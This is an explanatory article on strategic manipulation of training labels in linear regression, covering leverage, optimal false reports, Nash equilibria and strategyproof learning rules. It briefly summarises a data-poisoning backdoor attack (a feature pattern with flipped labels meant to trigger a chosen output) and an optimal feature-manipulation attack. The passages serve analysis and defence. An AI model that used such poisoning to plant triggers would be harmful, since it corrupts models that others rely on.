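# Strategic manipulation of training data in linear regression, and learning rules designed to resist it

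## Why would someone who supplies data for a regression report it falsely?

Linear regression predicts one number from others. An analyst gathers examples, each pairing some known values (the features) with the number to be predicted (the label), and finds the straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, that runs closest to the examples. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, list forecasting electricity demand, valuing homes and predicting medical costs among its current uses.

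The data for a regression often come from people or organisations that will be affected by its predictions, and they can shift the fitted line by reporting a false number. Textbooks mostly take the data as given, apart from some random error. Since the early 2000s, economists and computer scientists have studied how much harm false reports do and looked for learning rules (fixed procedures that turn reported data into a fitted model) under which nobody has a reason to misreport.

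The standard example is Zara, the Spanish clothing chain. *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (Caro and Gallien, 2007) describes how the company used to distribute its clothes. Every week, each store manager received a list of available articles, which didn't show how many the warehouse held, and replied with the quantity wanted in each size. SupplyChainBrain, which interviewed Zara's finance chief for *Combining Art With Science, Zara Competes With 'Fast Fashion'*, reports that managers could request any amount. When total requests exceeded the stock, a warehouse team reduced them. Managers' rewards depended mainly on sales in their own stores. A manager who needs 20 jackets and expects the warehouse to halve every request for a popular jacket therefore has an incentive to ask for 40.

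By June 2007, as INFORMS's *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineeer Its Global Distribution Process* recounts, Zara had moved all its stores to a process in which software works out the shipments. Regression comes in at this point. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, explain that the company now predicts each week's demand from past sales and also from the managers' requests. So the manager's old motive has a new outlet: a larger request raises the forecast, and a higher forecast brings a larger shipment. (Caro and Gallien's remark that managers often inflated their requests concerns the older procedure, and they offer it as a belief.)

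### Fitting a line

Take a simplified version of the problem. For each store $i$ the analyst knows one feature, last week's sales $x_i$, and wants to predict the label $y_i$, the number of jackets the store could sell next week. A straight line gives the prediction

$$\hat{y}_i = \beta_1 x_i + \beta_0 .$$

Fitting the model means choosing its coefficients, the slope $\beta_1$ and the intercept $\beta_0$. Each additional feature adds one coefficient. Let $x_i$ be the list of features with a 1 at the end, and $\beta$ the list of coefficients. The prediction is then $x_i^\top \beta$, the sum of each entry of $x_i$ times its coefficient. Let $d$ be the number of coefficients including the intercept, so $d = 2$ for a straight line. Huang and colleagues count this way. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, count only the features, so their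 $d$ is smaller by one.

The residual $r_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i$ is the gap between a label and its prediction. A good line has small residuals. Ordinary least squares (OLS), the usual way to fit one, picks the coefficients that minimise $\sum_i r_i^2$, while least absolute deviations (LAD) minimises $\sum_i |r_i|$. A single residual of 10 adds as much to the OLS sum as a hundred residuals of 1, but only as much to the LAD sum as ten of them. One distant point can therefore move an OLS line a good deal, which a dishonest supplier can exploit.

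The effect is easiest to see when there are no features and the analyst fits one number for everybody ($d = 1$). OLS then returns the mean of the reports, and LAD returns the median. Suppose three stores could sell 10, 12 and 20 jackets. If all three managers report honestly, the OLS forecast is 14, which is too low for the third store. Its manager can raise the forecast to exactly 20 by reporting 38. The other two stores then also get a forecast of 20, even though their managers reported honestly. Under LAD, the forecast is 12 whether the third manager reports 20, 38 or 1,000. That manager could change it only by reporting less than 12, which would move it even further below 20.

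### The standard model

*Strategy-Proof Estimations for Simple Regression* (Perote Peña and Perote Peña, 2003) proposed a class of regression rules that the people generating the data cannot manipulate to their advantage. Economists already knew from the Lucas critique that estimated relationships can shift once people respond to the policies built on them, but few had tried to design an estimator to address the problem. Dekel and colleagues then studied the question in machine learning, and most later work uses roughly the same set-up.

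There are $n$ suppliers (the literature says "agents"), each with one data point. Everybody knows the features $x_i$, and the supplier cannot alter them. Only the supplier knows the label $y_i$. The supplier reports a number $\tilde{y}_i$, which may differ from $y_i$, and a learning rule $f$, fixed beforehand, turns all the reports into coefficients. The resulting prediction at supplier $i$'s own point is $f_i(\tilde{y})$. There are no payments, and nobody checks the labels. The model also assumes nothing about where the labels come from, and Chen and colleagues point out that their results hold however the data arose. The Zara example fits this model only loosely, because the requests were one input to a forecast and not the labels themselves.

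What remains is to say what suppliers want. The standard assumption is that each cares only about the prediction at their own point and wants it as near as possible to their true label. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Formally, for any two predictions $a$ and $b$ on the same side of the truth,

$$b < a \le y_i \quad \text{or} \quad b > a \ge y_i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \text{supplier } i \text{ prefers } a \text{ to } b .$$

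Single-peaked preferences don't determine whether a supplier would rather have a prediction that is 3 too high or one that is 2 too low. One store manager may worry more about running out and another about leftover stock, and both have single-peaked preferences. Huang and colleagues use a narrower version in which the supplier's loss is $|\hat{y}_i - y_i|^p$ for some positive power $p$. If the learning rule is deterministic, the value of $p$ makes no difference, because the supplier ranks the possible predictions in the same order for every $p$.

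Someone who supplies data for a regression may report it falsely to bring the prediction closer to their true value. Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012), in *Strategic behavior in regressions*, give the example of a corporation that asks its divisions what they are spending this year, a figure it cannot verify until the year is over. It fits a line that predicts spending from the number of workers, and it will use the result to set next year's budgets. A division above the line looks wasteful and may expect punishment. A division below the line looks as if it could manage on less, and may expect a cut or a tougher target. Both would like the line to pass through their true figure so that they look normal. Under OLS, the division above the line should therefore overstate its spending to pull the line up, and the division below should understate it. In the paper's introduction, the overspending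 division reports a lower figure, which would push the line the wrong way, but the formal section has the direction right. Perote and colleagues see the same incentive in income taxes, in schemes for sharing the cost of a service and in pay based on estimated productivity.

The assumption that people most prefer an accurate prediction matters, and it may not hold in some of the obvious applications. A homeowner who pays tax on an assessed value would presumably like the assessment to be as low as possible, whatever the house is worth. If the owner's report can affect that assessment, no rule can guarantee that honesty is the owner's best choice. The Zara manager fits the model only if surplus jackets are a nuisance, so that the ideal shipment is exactly what the store can sell.

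### Rules that make honesty safe

A learning rule is strategyproof if no supplier can ever gain by a false report, whatever the others report. In symbols, for every supplier $i$, every true label $y_i$, every alternative report $\tilde{y}_i$ and every set of reports $\tilde{y}_{-i}$ from the other suppliers,

$$f_i(y_i, \tilde{y}_{-i}) \succeq_i f_i(\tilde{y}_i, \tilde{y}_{-i}),$$

where $\succeq_i$ means "is at least as good for supplier $i$ as". This has to hold for all single-peaked preferences, including the lopsided ones. It also has to hold when the other suppliers are lying, which makes it a strong demand but also a convenient one: a supplier who faces a strategyproof rule need not guess what anyone else knows or will do. In the three-store example the mean fails the test and the median passes.

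Suppliers may also collude. A rule is group strategyproof if no coalition can misreport so that at least one member gains and no member loses. Formally, there is no coalition $S$ with true labels $y_S$, no joint report $\tilde{y}_S$ and no set of outside reports $\tilde{y}_{-S}$ for which

$$f_i(\tilde{y}_S, \tilde{y}_{-S}) \succeq_i f_i(y_S, \tilde{y}_{-S}) \quad \text{for every } i \in S,$$

with a strict gain for at least one of them.

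A rule can be strategyproof without being group strategyproof, as Chen and colleagues show with an example in a short overview of their work. Two suppliers have data points at $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the rule draws the line through $(x_1, \tilde{y}_2)$ and $(x_2, \tilde{y}_1)$, so each supplier's prediction is whatever the other one reported. Neither can affect their own prediction, so neither can gain by lying alone. But if they agree beforehand to report each other's true labels, both get a perfect prediction.

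It is easy to design a rule that gives no one a reason to lie if accuracy doesn't matter. The rule that always returns the flat line $y = 0$ is group strategyproof, because no report changes the result, but it is useless for prediction. If the true labels lie exactly on a sloping line, OLS with honest data predicts them without error, while the flat line misses nearly all of them. A useful rule must therefore also predict accurately. Chen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both measure accuracy by comparing the total squared error on the true labels with the smallest total that any choice of coefficients could reach. OLS on honest data reaches that minimum by definition, but using OLS gives people an incentive to report false data.

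### Random, strategic and adversarial errors

Suppose a store could sell 20 jackets, but its entry in the data is 38. A clerk may have mistyped the number, the manager may have wanted more stock, or someone may have wanted the company's forecasts to fail. These causes call for very different remedies, even though the entry looks the same in each case.

Statisticians have long dealt with random noise, meaning errors unrelated to anyone's interests. If these errors are as likely to be high as low, they tend to cancel out as the data accumulate. Adversarial corruption is the other extreme. The analyst assumes that an opponent chooses the false entries to ruin the model, and looks for a guarantee that holds even for the worst possible choice. Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, consider the random view too benign and the adversarial view too pessimistic,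 and Chen and colleagues add that the adversarial approach generally leads to negative results.

Strategic noise falls between random error and sabotage. The supplier lies only for gain, and the gain depends on the learning rule, which the analyst controls. Dekel and colleagues therefore aim to discourage people from adding bad data, whereas other algorithms aim to tolerate it. When this works, the data need no filtering. But it works only on suppliers whose motives match the model. A strategyproof rule gives a saboteur no reason to be honest, since the saboteur does not care about the prediction at their own point.

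### Where the models differ

Most papers in this field change part of the standard model, and one thing they change is what a supplier can falsify. Usually it is the labels, but some models let suppliers misstate their features, and a supplier who hands over a whole dataset can also invent entries. The experiments in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026), which concern classification (predicting a category instead of a number), include both false labels and invented entries. In one, a data source gives each of its points a wrong label with probability 5%. In the other, the source copies a tenth of its points, moves two of the copies' features just outside the range of its real data, labels all the copies with the same class and adds them to what it submits. This falsification of training data happens before the model exists, so it differs from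 the better-known problem of people adjusting their features to get a favourable answer from a finished model.

A supplier can also hold more than one data point. Dekel and colleagues imagine a search company that pays internet users to score web pages for given queries and trains its ranking function on the scores. For the query "Jaguar", an animal lover may mark down the car maker's site to raise pages about the cat, and a car enthusiast may mark it up in response. Each rater has opinions about many pages and cares about some more than others. A false score that improves the ranking for one query may worsen it for another, so the rater, unlike a supplier with a single point, has to weigh predictions against each other.

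Some suppliers report falsely because they worry about what the fitted model might reveal about them, others because they want to avoid the work of measuring carefully, and saboteurs because they want the model to be wrong. Hossain and Shah allow a dataset to contain both honest and strategic suppliers, without the analyst knowing which are which.

Finally, some models let the analyst pay or charge suppliers, and some require a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. The usual one is Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility, which means that if everyone else tells the truth, telling the truth is also a supplier's best choice on average, given what the supplier believes about the others' data. Under a strategyproof rule, telling the truth is a supplier's best choice whatever the others report.

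## How far can one false report move a least-squares fit?

In an OLS model with an intercept, a supplier who is free to report any number can move the prediction at their own point to any value they want. Suppliers differ only in how large a lie they need. How far the prediction moves per unit of the lie depends only on the features, which are public, so anyone can calculate it before any reports come in.

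### The hat matrix

Stack the suppliers' feature lists into a table $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and their reports into a column $\tilde{y}$. The OLS sum is then $\|\tilde{y} - X\beta\|^2$. At its minimum the derivative is zero, so $X^\top(\tilde{y} - X\hat{\beta}) = 0$. Provided that no column of $X$ is a combination of the others, this has one solution, and multiplying it by $X$ gives the predictions:

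$$\hat{\beta} = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \tilde{y}, \qquad \hat{y} = H\tilde{y}, \qquad H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top .$$

Statisticians call $H$ the hat matrix because it turns $y$ into $\hat{y}$. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit the name to John Tukey.

Each prediction is therefore a weighted sum of all the reports, with weights from $H$. If supplier $i$ changes their report by $t$ and nobody else changes theirs, then

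$$\Delta \hat{y}_i = H_{ii}\,t, \qquad \Delta \hat{y}_j = H_{ji}\,t, \qquad \Delta\hat{\beta} = (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,t .$$

The diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ is supplier $i$'s leverage. $H$ doesn't depend on the labels, so each additional unit by which supplier $i$ misreports its label moves the line by the same amount, however implausible the report becomes.

For a straight line, the entries of $H$ are simple enough to work out by hand:

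$$H_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})^2}, \qquad H_{ii} = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_k (x_k-\bar{x})^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the feature. The $1/n$ is the effect of a false report on the height of the line, and it is the same for everybody. The other term is the effect on the tilt. A supplier at the average can only raise or lower the whole line, which takes it away from everyone else's reports. A supplier far from the average can tilt it, and a tilt that moves the far end a long way barely disturbs the predictions in the middle, where most of the data usually are. The squared errors there put up little resistance, so remote points have the most power.

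There is only so much leverage to go round. The leverages add up to the trace of $H$ (the sum of its diagonal), and a trace stays the same when the factors of a product rotate:

$$\sum_i H_{ii} = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\right) = \operatorname{tr}\!\left((X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top X\right) = \operatorname{tr}(I_d) = d .$$

The average leverage is thus $d/n$. Each leverage is at most 1, and at least $1/n$ if the model has an intercept. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest paying particular attention to any point whose leverage is more than twice the average.

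With several features, a supplier can have high leverage without looking unusual on any one of them. Hoaglin and Welsch use data on ten wooden beams, with strength as the label and specific gravity and moisture content as the features. Beam 4 is not extreme on either feature, but it is light and fairly dry, whereas light beams in this set tend to be moist. Its leverage is 0.604, the highest of the ten.

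### The best false report

Let $r_i$ be the residual that supplier $i$ would have after an honest report, given whatever the others report. The supplier wants the prediction to move by $r_i$, and each unit of lie moves it by $H_{ii}$. The ideal report is therefore

$$\tilde{y}_i^{*} = y_i + \frac{r_i}{H_{ii}} .$$

In the example of the three stores, the third manager's honest residual was $20 - 14 = 6$ and each store's leverage was $1/3$, which gives the earlier figure of $20 + 6/(1/3) = 38$.

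Another way to see the formula is to ask what OLS would predict for supplier $i$ from the other suppliers' data alone. Call this $\hat{y}_{(i)}$. If the supplier reported exactly $\hat{y}_{(i)}$, their point would lie on the others' line and change nothing. From there, every further unit counts with weight $H_{ii}$, so

$$\hat{y}_i = (1 - H_{ii})\,\hat{y}_{(i)} + H_{ii}\,\tilde{y}_i .$$

The prediction at a supplier's own point is a weighted average of the value they report and the value predicted by a line fitted to everyone else's data, with the leverage $H_{ii}$ as the weight on their report. To make the prediction equal their true value, the supplier has to exaggerate its distance from the others' line by a factor of $1/H_{ii}$. If the leverage is 1, the prediction already equals the report, so the supplier does best by reporting the true value.

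Suppliers can usually report only values within certain limits. If reports must lie between $a$ and $b$, the best report is $\tilde{y}_i^{*}$ if it falls in that range, and otherwise the nearer limit. Hossain and Shah prove that this best report is always unique, and that it depends only on the supplier's true label, not on whether they mind a prediction that is too high more than one that is too low. This is because the prediction rises steadily with the report, so every step towards the target is an improvement.

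The formula assumes that the supplier knows $r_i$, which depends on the other reports, but a rough estimate is enough to benefit. If the supplier misjudges the residual by $\delta$, the prediction misses the truth by $\delta$, which is still closer than under an honest report as long as $\delta$ is smaller than the residual. A supplier who knows only that they are above the line can gain by exaggerating a little.

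### Eight people and one lie

Perote and colleagues explained this to the participants in their laboratory study with an example about income tax. Eight people have incomes of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16. Each person has a "contribution" (the label) and wants the fitted line to pass close to it. The true contributions are 4.4, 2.3, 10.8, 6.5, 15, 15.8, 12.1 and 10.

The average income is 9 and the squared distances from it add up to 168. With honest reports, the fitted line is $\hat{y} = 3.63 + 0.665x$. The person with income 16 has a leverage of $1/8 + 49/168 = 5/12$, or about 0.42, and a prediction of about 14.3, well above their true 10. (By the rule of twice the average, which is 0.5 here, this person wouldn't even count as a high-leverage point.)

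In the instructions, this person reports 2.3. That is a lie of $-7.7$, so their prediction falls by $7.7 \times 5/12 \approx 3.2$, to about 11.1. Participants earned 5 units minus the distance between the prediction and the truth, so the lie raises this person's payoff from 0.7 to 3.9. The other predictions move as well:

| Income | True label | Prediction, all honest | Shift per unit of lie at 16 | Prediction after the lie | Error before | Error after |
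|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | −1/6 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 6.3 | −1/12 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 7.6 | 0 | 7.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 8.9 | 1/12 | 8.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 15 | 10.3 | 1/6 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 15.8 | 11.6 | 1/4 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| 14 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 1/3 | 10.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 10 | 14.3 | 5/12 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 1.1 |

The line pivots around income 6. Of the other seven people, five get a worse prediction, the person at 8 gets a better one, and the person at 6 gets the same one as before.

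This person could do better by reporting a value lower than 2.3. The residual under honest reporting is $-4.27$, so the ideal report is $10 - 4.27 \times 12/5 = -0.24$. The study allowed only reports from 0 to 24, so the best permitted report is 0, which brings the prediction to about 10.1.

The person at income 6 could tell a smaller lie, reporting 15.8 instead of 10.8. The leverage there is only $5/28$, or about 0.18, so a lie of 5 units raises the prediction by 0.9, from 7.6 to 8.5. To raise the prediction to 10.8, this person would have to report 28.6, which is over the limit. Even a report of 24 would raise it only to about 10.0.

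### What the lie costs everyone else

The false report of 2.3 raises the total squared error on the true labels from about 91.1 to 115.8. The liar's squared error falls from 18.2 to 1.1, while the combined squared error of the other seven rises from 72.9 to 114.7.

A general formula gives the increase. The lie changes the predictions by $t$ times column $i$ of $H$. The honest residuals are perpendicular to any change that OLS can make to its predictions, so the squared lengths simply add. Column $i$ of $H$ has squared length $H_{ii}$, because $H$ is symmetric and $H^2 = H$. The total squared error on the true labels therefore rises by exactly

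$$H_{ii}\,t^2 ,$$

which here is $\tfrac{5}{12} \times 7.7^2 \approx 24.7$. Any lie makes the overall fit worse, whichever direction it goes in.

A supplier who lies just enough to get a perfect prediction sets $t = r_i/H_{ii}$, and the increase becomes $r_i^2/H_{ii}$. So for a given residual, a supplier with low leverage does more damage than one with high leverage, because they have to tell a much bigger lie, which also shifts everyone else's predictions.

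However, a lie of 10 can shift another supplier's prediction by at most 5. Mohammadi (2016), in *On the Bounds for Diagonal and Off-Diagonal Elements of the Hat Matrix*, shows that $H_{ij}$ always lies between $-1/2$ and $1/2$ when $i$ and $j$ are different suppliers, and that an intercept raises the lower bound to $1/n - 1/2$.

### Does more data help?

The leverages always add up to $d$, so their average falls as data accumulate. But an individual's leverage need not fall, so one liar among 800 people may matter as much as one among eight.

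Suppose the analyst adds 99 copies of each of the eight people's data, making 800 people in all. The fitted line stays where it was, but the leverage of one person at income 16 drops from $5/12$ to $1/240$, so reporting 0 instead of 10 moves their prediction by only 0.04. If instead the 792 added people all have an income of 6, the leverage of the person at 16 is still exactly $5/12$. This is because changing that person's report already turned the line around its point at income 6. The added people fix the line's height there but do not help determine its slope, so reporting 0 instead of 10 still moves the prediction at 16 by about 4.2.

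In the extreme case Mohammadi describes, all suppliers but one have the same feature value, and the one who differs has a leverage of 1, however many others there are. That supplier has no reason to lie to improve their own prediction, since it always equals their report, but they alone determine the slope.

Low leverage also protects the fit only if something limits the size of the lie. In the version with 100 of each person, someone at 16 could still get a perfect prediction by reporting $-1{,}014$. Limiting reports to between 0 and 24 rules that out. Without a range or some other check that catches absurd numbers, a person can move the fit just as far in a larger dataset by telling a bigger lie.

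### What a penalty on the coefficients does

Analysts often add a penalty for large coefficients, a practice known as regularisation. Ridge regression, a common version, adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the squared errors, usually leaving out the intercept. For a straight line, a supplier's influence on their own prediction becomes

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_k (x_k-\bar{x})^2 + \lambda} .$$

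Setting $\lambda = 168$ in the eight-person example cuts the influence of the person at 16 from 0.42 to 0.27. No penalty of this kind can reduce it below $1/8$, because each person can still raise or lower the whole line.

The penalty does not remove the incentive to lie. Hossain and Shah prove that a supplier's prediction still rises strictly with their report under any convex, differentiable penalty, and also when the rule raises the residuals to another power greater than 1 instead of squaring them. The penalty may even strengthen some people's motive to lie, since it distorts the fit when everyone is honest. With $\lambda = 168$ the slope halves, and the honest residual of the person at income 12 grows from 4.2 to 5.2.

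A penalty is not a dependable defence against sabotage either. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, analyse an attacker who adds a fixed pattern to the features of some data points and flips their labels from $-1$ to $+1$, hoping that the model will later give a positive output whenever the pattern appears. A larger penalty weakens the pattern's effect on the coefficients, but the share of poisoned data matters far more. At settings they consider reasonable, a larger penalty even tended to make the attack more successful. This can happen because success depends on how large the pattern's effect is compared with the random spread of the outputs, and the penalty shrinks both.

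### If suppliers can also falsify their features

So far leverage has been something a supplier is stuck with. That changes if they can misstate their features. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, study an attacker who sees the whole dataset and adds one point with features $x_0$ and label $y_0$. If $\hat{\beta}_0$ denotes the coefficients fitted to the clean data and $A = (X^\top X)^{-1}$, the new coefficients are

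$$\hat{\beta} = \hat{\beta}_0 + \frac{A x_0\,(y_0 - x_0^\top\hat{\beta}_0)}{1 + x_0^\top A x_0} .$$

The label affects the fit only through the gap between $y_0$ and the old prediction, and the change in the fit is proportional to that gap, as before. The features appear in both the numerator and the denominator. They also determine the new point's leverage, $x_0^\top A x_0/(1 + x_0^\top A x_0)$, which approaches 1 as the point moves further out.

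In the eight-person example, if the person with income 16 could claim an income of 40, their leverage would rise from 0.42 to 0.90. The fitted line would then pass close to almost any label they reported at 40. Because the leverages must add up to 2, the other seven people would share 1.10 instead of 1.58, so a false feature also reduces the influence of honest suppliers. Li and colleagues cap the combined size of the features and label that the attacker may choose, and derive an exact formula for the single point that moves a chosen coefficient furthest under that cap.

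## What happens if everyone distorts their data and the learner keeps using least squares?

If only one supplier lies, it can calculate its best false report with a formula, because the other reports are fixed. When several suppliers lie, each one's best report depends on what the others report, so they can keep responding to each other with bigger lies. Hossain and Shah prove that an equilibrium, where no supplier can do better by changing only its own report, exists as long as reports have to stay within fixed limits, and that every equilibrium gives the same fitted model.

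Their analysis covers all rules that choose the coefficients $\beta$ to minimise

$$\sum_i |\tilde{y}_i - x_i^\top\beta|^p + R(\beta)$$

for some power $p$ greater than 1 and some convex, differentiable penalty $R$. OLS is the case $p=2$ with no penalty, and ridge regression also belongs to the class. (Hossain and Shah count the lasso too, which penalises the absolute sizes of the coefficients. That penalty has a kink at zero, though, and their proofs assume a differentiable one.) True labels and reports all lie between 0 and 1. Some suppliers may be honest.

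### Two suppliers and an average

Suppose there are no features, so that OLS returns the mean of the reports, and two suppliers have true values of 0.4 and 0.5. If both are honest, the mean is 0.45. Now suppose they take turns, each giving the best reply to the other's latest report. The first supplier reports 0.3, lowering the mean to 0.4. The second reports 0.7, raising it to 0.5. The first then goes down to 0.1, and the second goes up to 0.9. To get the mean back to 0.4, the first supplier would have to report $-0.1$, which isn't allowed, so they report 0. The second reports 1, and the mean is 0.5.

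The reports stop changing there because the second supplier has exactly the mean they wanted, and the first would like a lower mean but can't report less than 0. This set of reports is a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning that no supplier can gain by changing only their own report. The resulting mean is only 0.05 away from the honest mean, even though the reports are very different from the true values.

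The stopping point depends on which reports the suppliers may choose. If each could report only 0, 1 or the truth, honest reporting by all of them would also be an equilibrium. The first supplier could then lower the mean only by reporting 0, which would move the mean from 0.45 to 0.25, further from 0.4.

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, had already shown that averaging has exactly one equilibrium outcome. Suppliers whose true value is above it report 1 and those below it report 0. In a large group, the outcome is therefore roughly the number $y$ for which a share $y$ of the suppliers have true values above $y$. If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, their mean is 0.2, but the equilibrium outcome is about 0.29. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both are 0.5 because the upward and downward exaggerations cancel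 out.

### Satisfied or stuck

The same pattern holds with features. Hossain and Shah show that a set of reports is an equilibrium exactly when every strategic supplier $i$ meets one of these conditions:

$$\hat{y}_i = y_i, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat{y}_i > y_i \text{ and } \tilde{y}_i = 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat{y}_i < y_i \text{ and } \tilde{y}_i = 1 .$$

A supplier's prediction always rises with their report, so anyone who is dissatisfied and still has room to move will move.

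Barring coincidences, a model with $d$ coefficients can pass exactly through only $d$ of the true points, so it can satisfy at most $d$ strategic suppliers, and the rest must report 0 or 1. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for weighted averages. If the true values all differ, at most one supplier reports a value other than 0 or 1, and that supplier gets the outcome they want. Each supplier is in effect voting on whether the fit should be higher or lower at their own point. In a regression with 100 strategic suppliers and seven coefficients, at least 93 of the reports would be 0 or 1, which an analyst would easily notice in the raw data.

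An equilibrium exists because each supplier always has a unique best reply, which changes continuously with the others' reports. Replacing every report at once with its supplier's best reply is therefore a continuous map from lists of numbers between 0 and 1 to other such lists. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one list maps to itself, and in that list every supplier is already giving their best reply.

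To see why the fitted model is unique, suppose there were two equilibria, A and B, with different models. Take a supplier whose prediction is higher in A than in B. If their true label is below the prediction in A, they want a lower one and must already be reporting 0 there. If it isn't, their label is above the prediction in B, and they must be reporting 1 there. Either way, they report no more in A than in B, although their prediction is higher in A. OLS can't produce this pattern across all suppliers. If $u$ is the list of differences between the two sets of reports, the predictions differ by $Hu$, where $H$ is the hat matrix, and

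$$\sum_i u_i (Hu)_i = u^\top H u = \|Hu\|^2 > 0 ,$$

whereas the argument just given makes every term of the sum zero or negative. For other values of $p$ and for penalised rules, Hossain and Shah reach a similar contradiction by comparing the sums that the two models minimise.

The equilibrium model is unique, but different sets of reports can produce it. If the true points all lie on one line, any set of reports from which OLS recovers that line is an equilibrium. Other rules whose predictions are weighted sums of the reports may not have a unique equilibrium model. Hossain and Shah give an example with two suppliers whose true labels are both 0, and a rule that predicts $0.8\tilde{y}_1 - \tilde{y}_2$ for the first and $-1.2\tilde{y}_1 + \tilde{y}_2$ for the second. If both report 0, both predictions are correct. If both report 1, both predictions are $-0.2$, and neither supplier can raise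 their report any further to bring their prediction closer to 0.

### Finding the equilibrium

Hossain and Shah suggest searching for the equilibrium by trying every combination in which each strategic supplier reports 0, 1 or the truth. With $m$ strategic suppliers this takes $3^m$ trials, and it can miss the equilibrium. For example, if the learner averages the reports of two suppliers whose true values are 0.1 and 0.3, the equilibrium reports are 0 and 0.6, but the search only tries 0, 0.3 and 1 for the second supplier.

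There is a better method for OLS. Li, Wu and colleagues show that averaging has a potential function, a single quantity that falls whenever a supplier changes their report to their own benefit. Their construction carries over to regression, where the function is

$$\phi(\tilde{y}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\tilde{y}^\top H \tilde{y} - y^\top \tilde{y} .$$

The derivative of $\phi$ with respect to supplier $i$'s report is $\hat{y}_i - y_i$, the prediction minus the truth. At the minimum of $\phi$ within the limits, each strategic supplier's derivative is zero, or their report is at a limit and $\phi$ could fall further only if the report crossed it. This is the same as the equilibrium condition. The function is convex, so standard optimisation software can find its minimum even for large datasets. Suppliers who take turns giving best replies also minimise $\phi$, one report at a time.

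### A strategyproof rule with the same result

An analyst could remove the suppliers' need to lie by asking for their true labels, calculating the equilibrium that would follow if suppliers with those labels played the OLS game, and returning the equilibrium model. Hossain and Shah prove that this rule is strategyproof.

To see why, suppose that what the other suppliers tell the analyst is fixed. The analyst enters a number $\lambda$ as supplier $i$'s report in the OLS game and lets the others reach equilibrium around it. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, $i$'s prediction takes every value between a lowest value $a$ and a highest value $b$. If $i$ has told the truth, the equilibrium prediction is $y_i$ when $y_i$ lies between $a$ and $b$, $a$ when $y_i$ is below $a$, and $b$ when $y_i$ is above $b$. The truth therefore gives $i$ the available prediction nearest to $y_i$, while a false label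 can only give another value between $a$ and $b$.

This result is stronger than usual because honesty is a best reply whatever the others report. In general, when the analyst plays an equilibrium on everyone's behalf, honesty is a best reply only if the others are honest too. For averaging, the new rule returns the median of the $n$ true labels and the fixed numbers $1/n, 2/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$. In the example with two suppliers, the labels are 0.4 and 0.5 and the only fixed number is 0.5, so the rule returns 0.5, as before.

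The analyst gets true data this way, but the fitted model is no better than the one OLS would produce from the distorted data. Whether that is good enough depends on how accurate the model is at equilibrium.

### The price of anarchy

Hossain and Shah measure the damage by the price of anarchy, which compares the squared error at equilibrium with the squared error of OLS on honest data and takes the worst case over all possible labels:

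$$\max_{y \in [0,1]^n} \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i^{\,\text{eq}})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i^{\,\text{OLS}})^2} .$$

Both errors are measured against the true labels and include the honest suppliers' points.

When the analyst fits a constant without a penalty, the price of anarchy is between $n$ and $2n$, even if only one supplier is strategic. For example, if 99 of 100 suppliers have a true value of 1 and the last has a true value of 0.99, the honest mean is 0.9999. At equilibrium, the last supplier reports 0, which lowers the mean to 0.99. The total squared error rises a hundredfold, from 0.000099 to 0.0099, but no prediction is off by more than 0.01.

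A large ratio can therefore correspond to a trivial loss. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) instead bounds the distance between the equilibrium and the honest mean. If the outcome in a large group is $y$, a share $y$ of the true values are at least $y$, so the honest mean is at least $y^2$. With an honest mean of 0.5, the outcome can't exceed $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, and by symmetry it can't be less than about 0.29. For the same honest mean, the median, which LAD returns, could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. For instance, if 51 suppliers have a true value of 0 and 49 have a true value of 1, the median is 0. Averaging gives 0.49 even if the suppliers are strategic, because their honest reports are already extreme. The average of strategic reports can therefore be closer to the honest mean than the median is.

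### Four suppliers and an unbounded ratio

Hossain and Shah prove that the price of anarchy has no upper limit when the fitted line can slope. Their example has four suppliers with feature values 0, $(1-e)/2$, $(1+e)/2$ and 1, where $e$ is a small positive number. The outer suppliers have true labels of 0 and 1, and the middle two want slightly different predictions. The figures for OLS with $e = 0.1$ are as follows.

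| Feature | True label | Prediction, all honest | Report at equilibrium | Prediction at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.054 |
| 0.45 | 0.4554 | 0.4501 | 1 | 0.4554 |
| 0.55 | 0.5446 | 0.5499 | 0 | 0.5446 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9995 | 1 | 0.946 |

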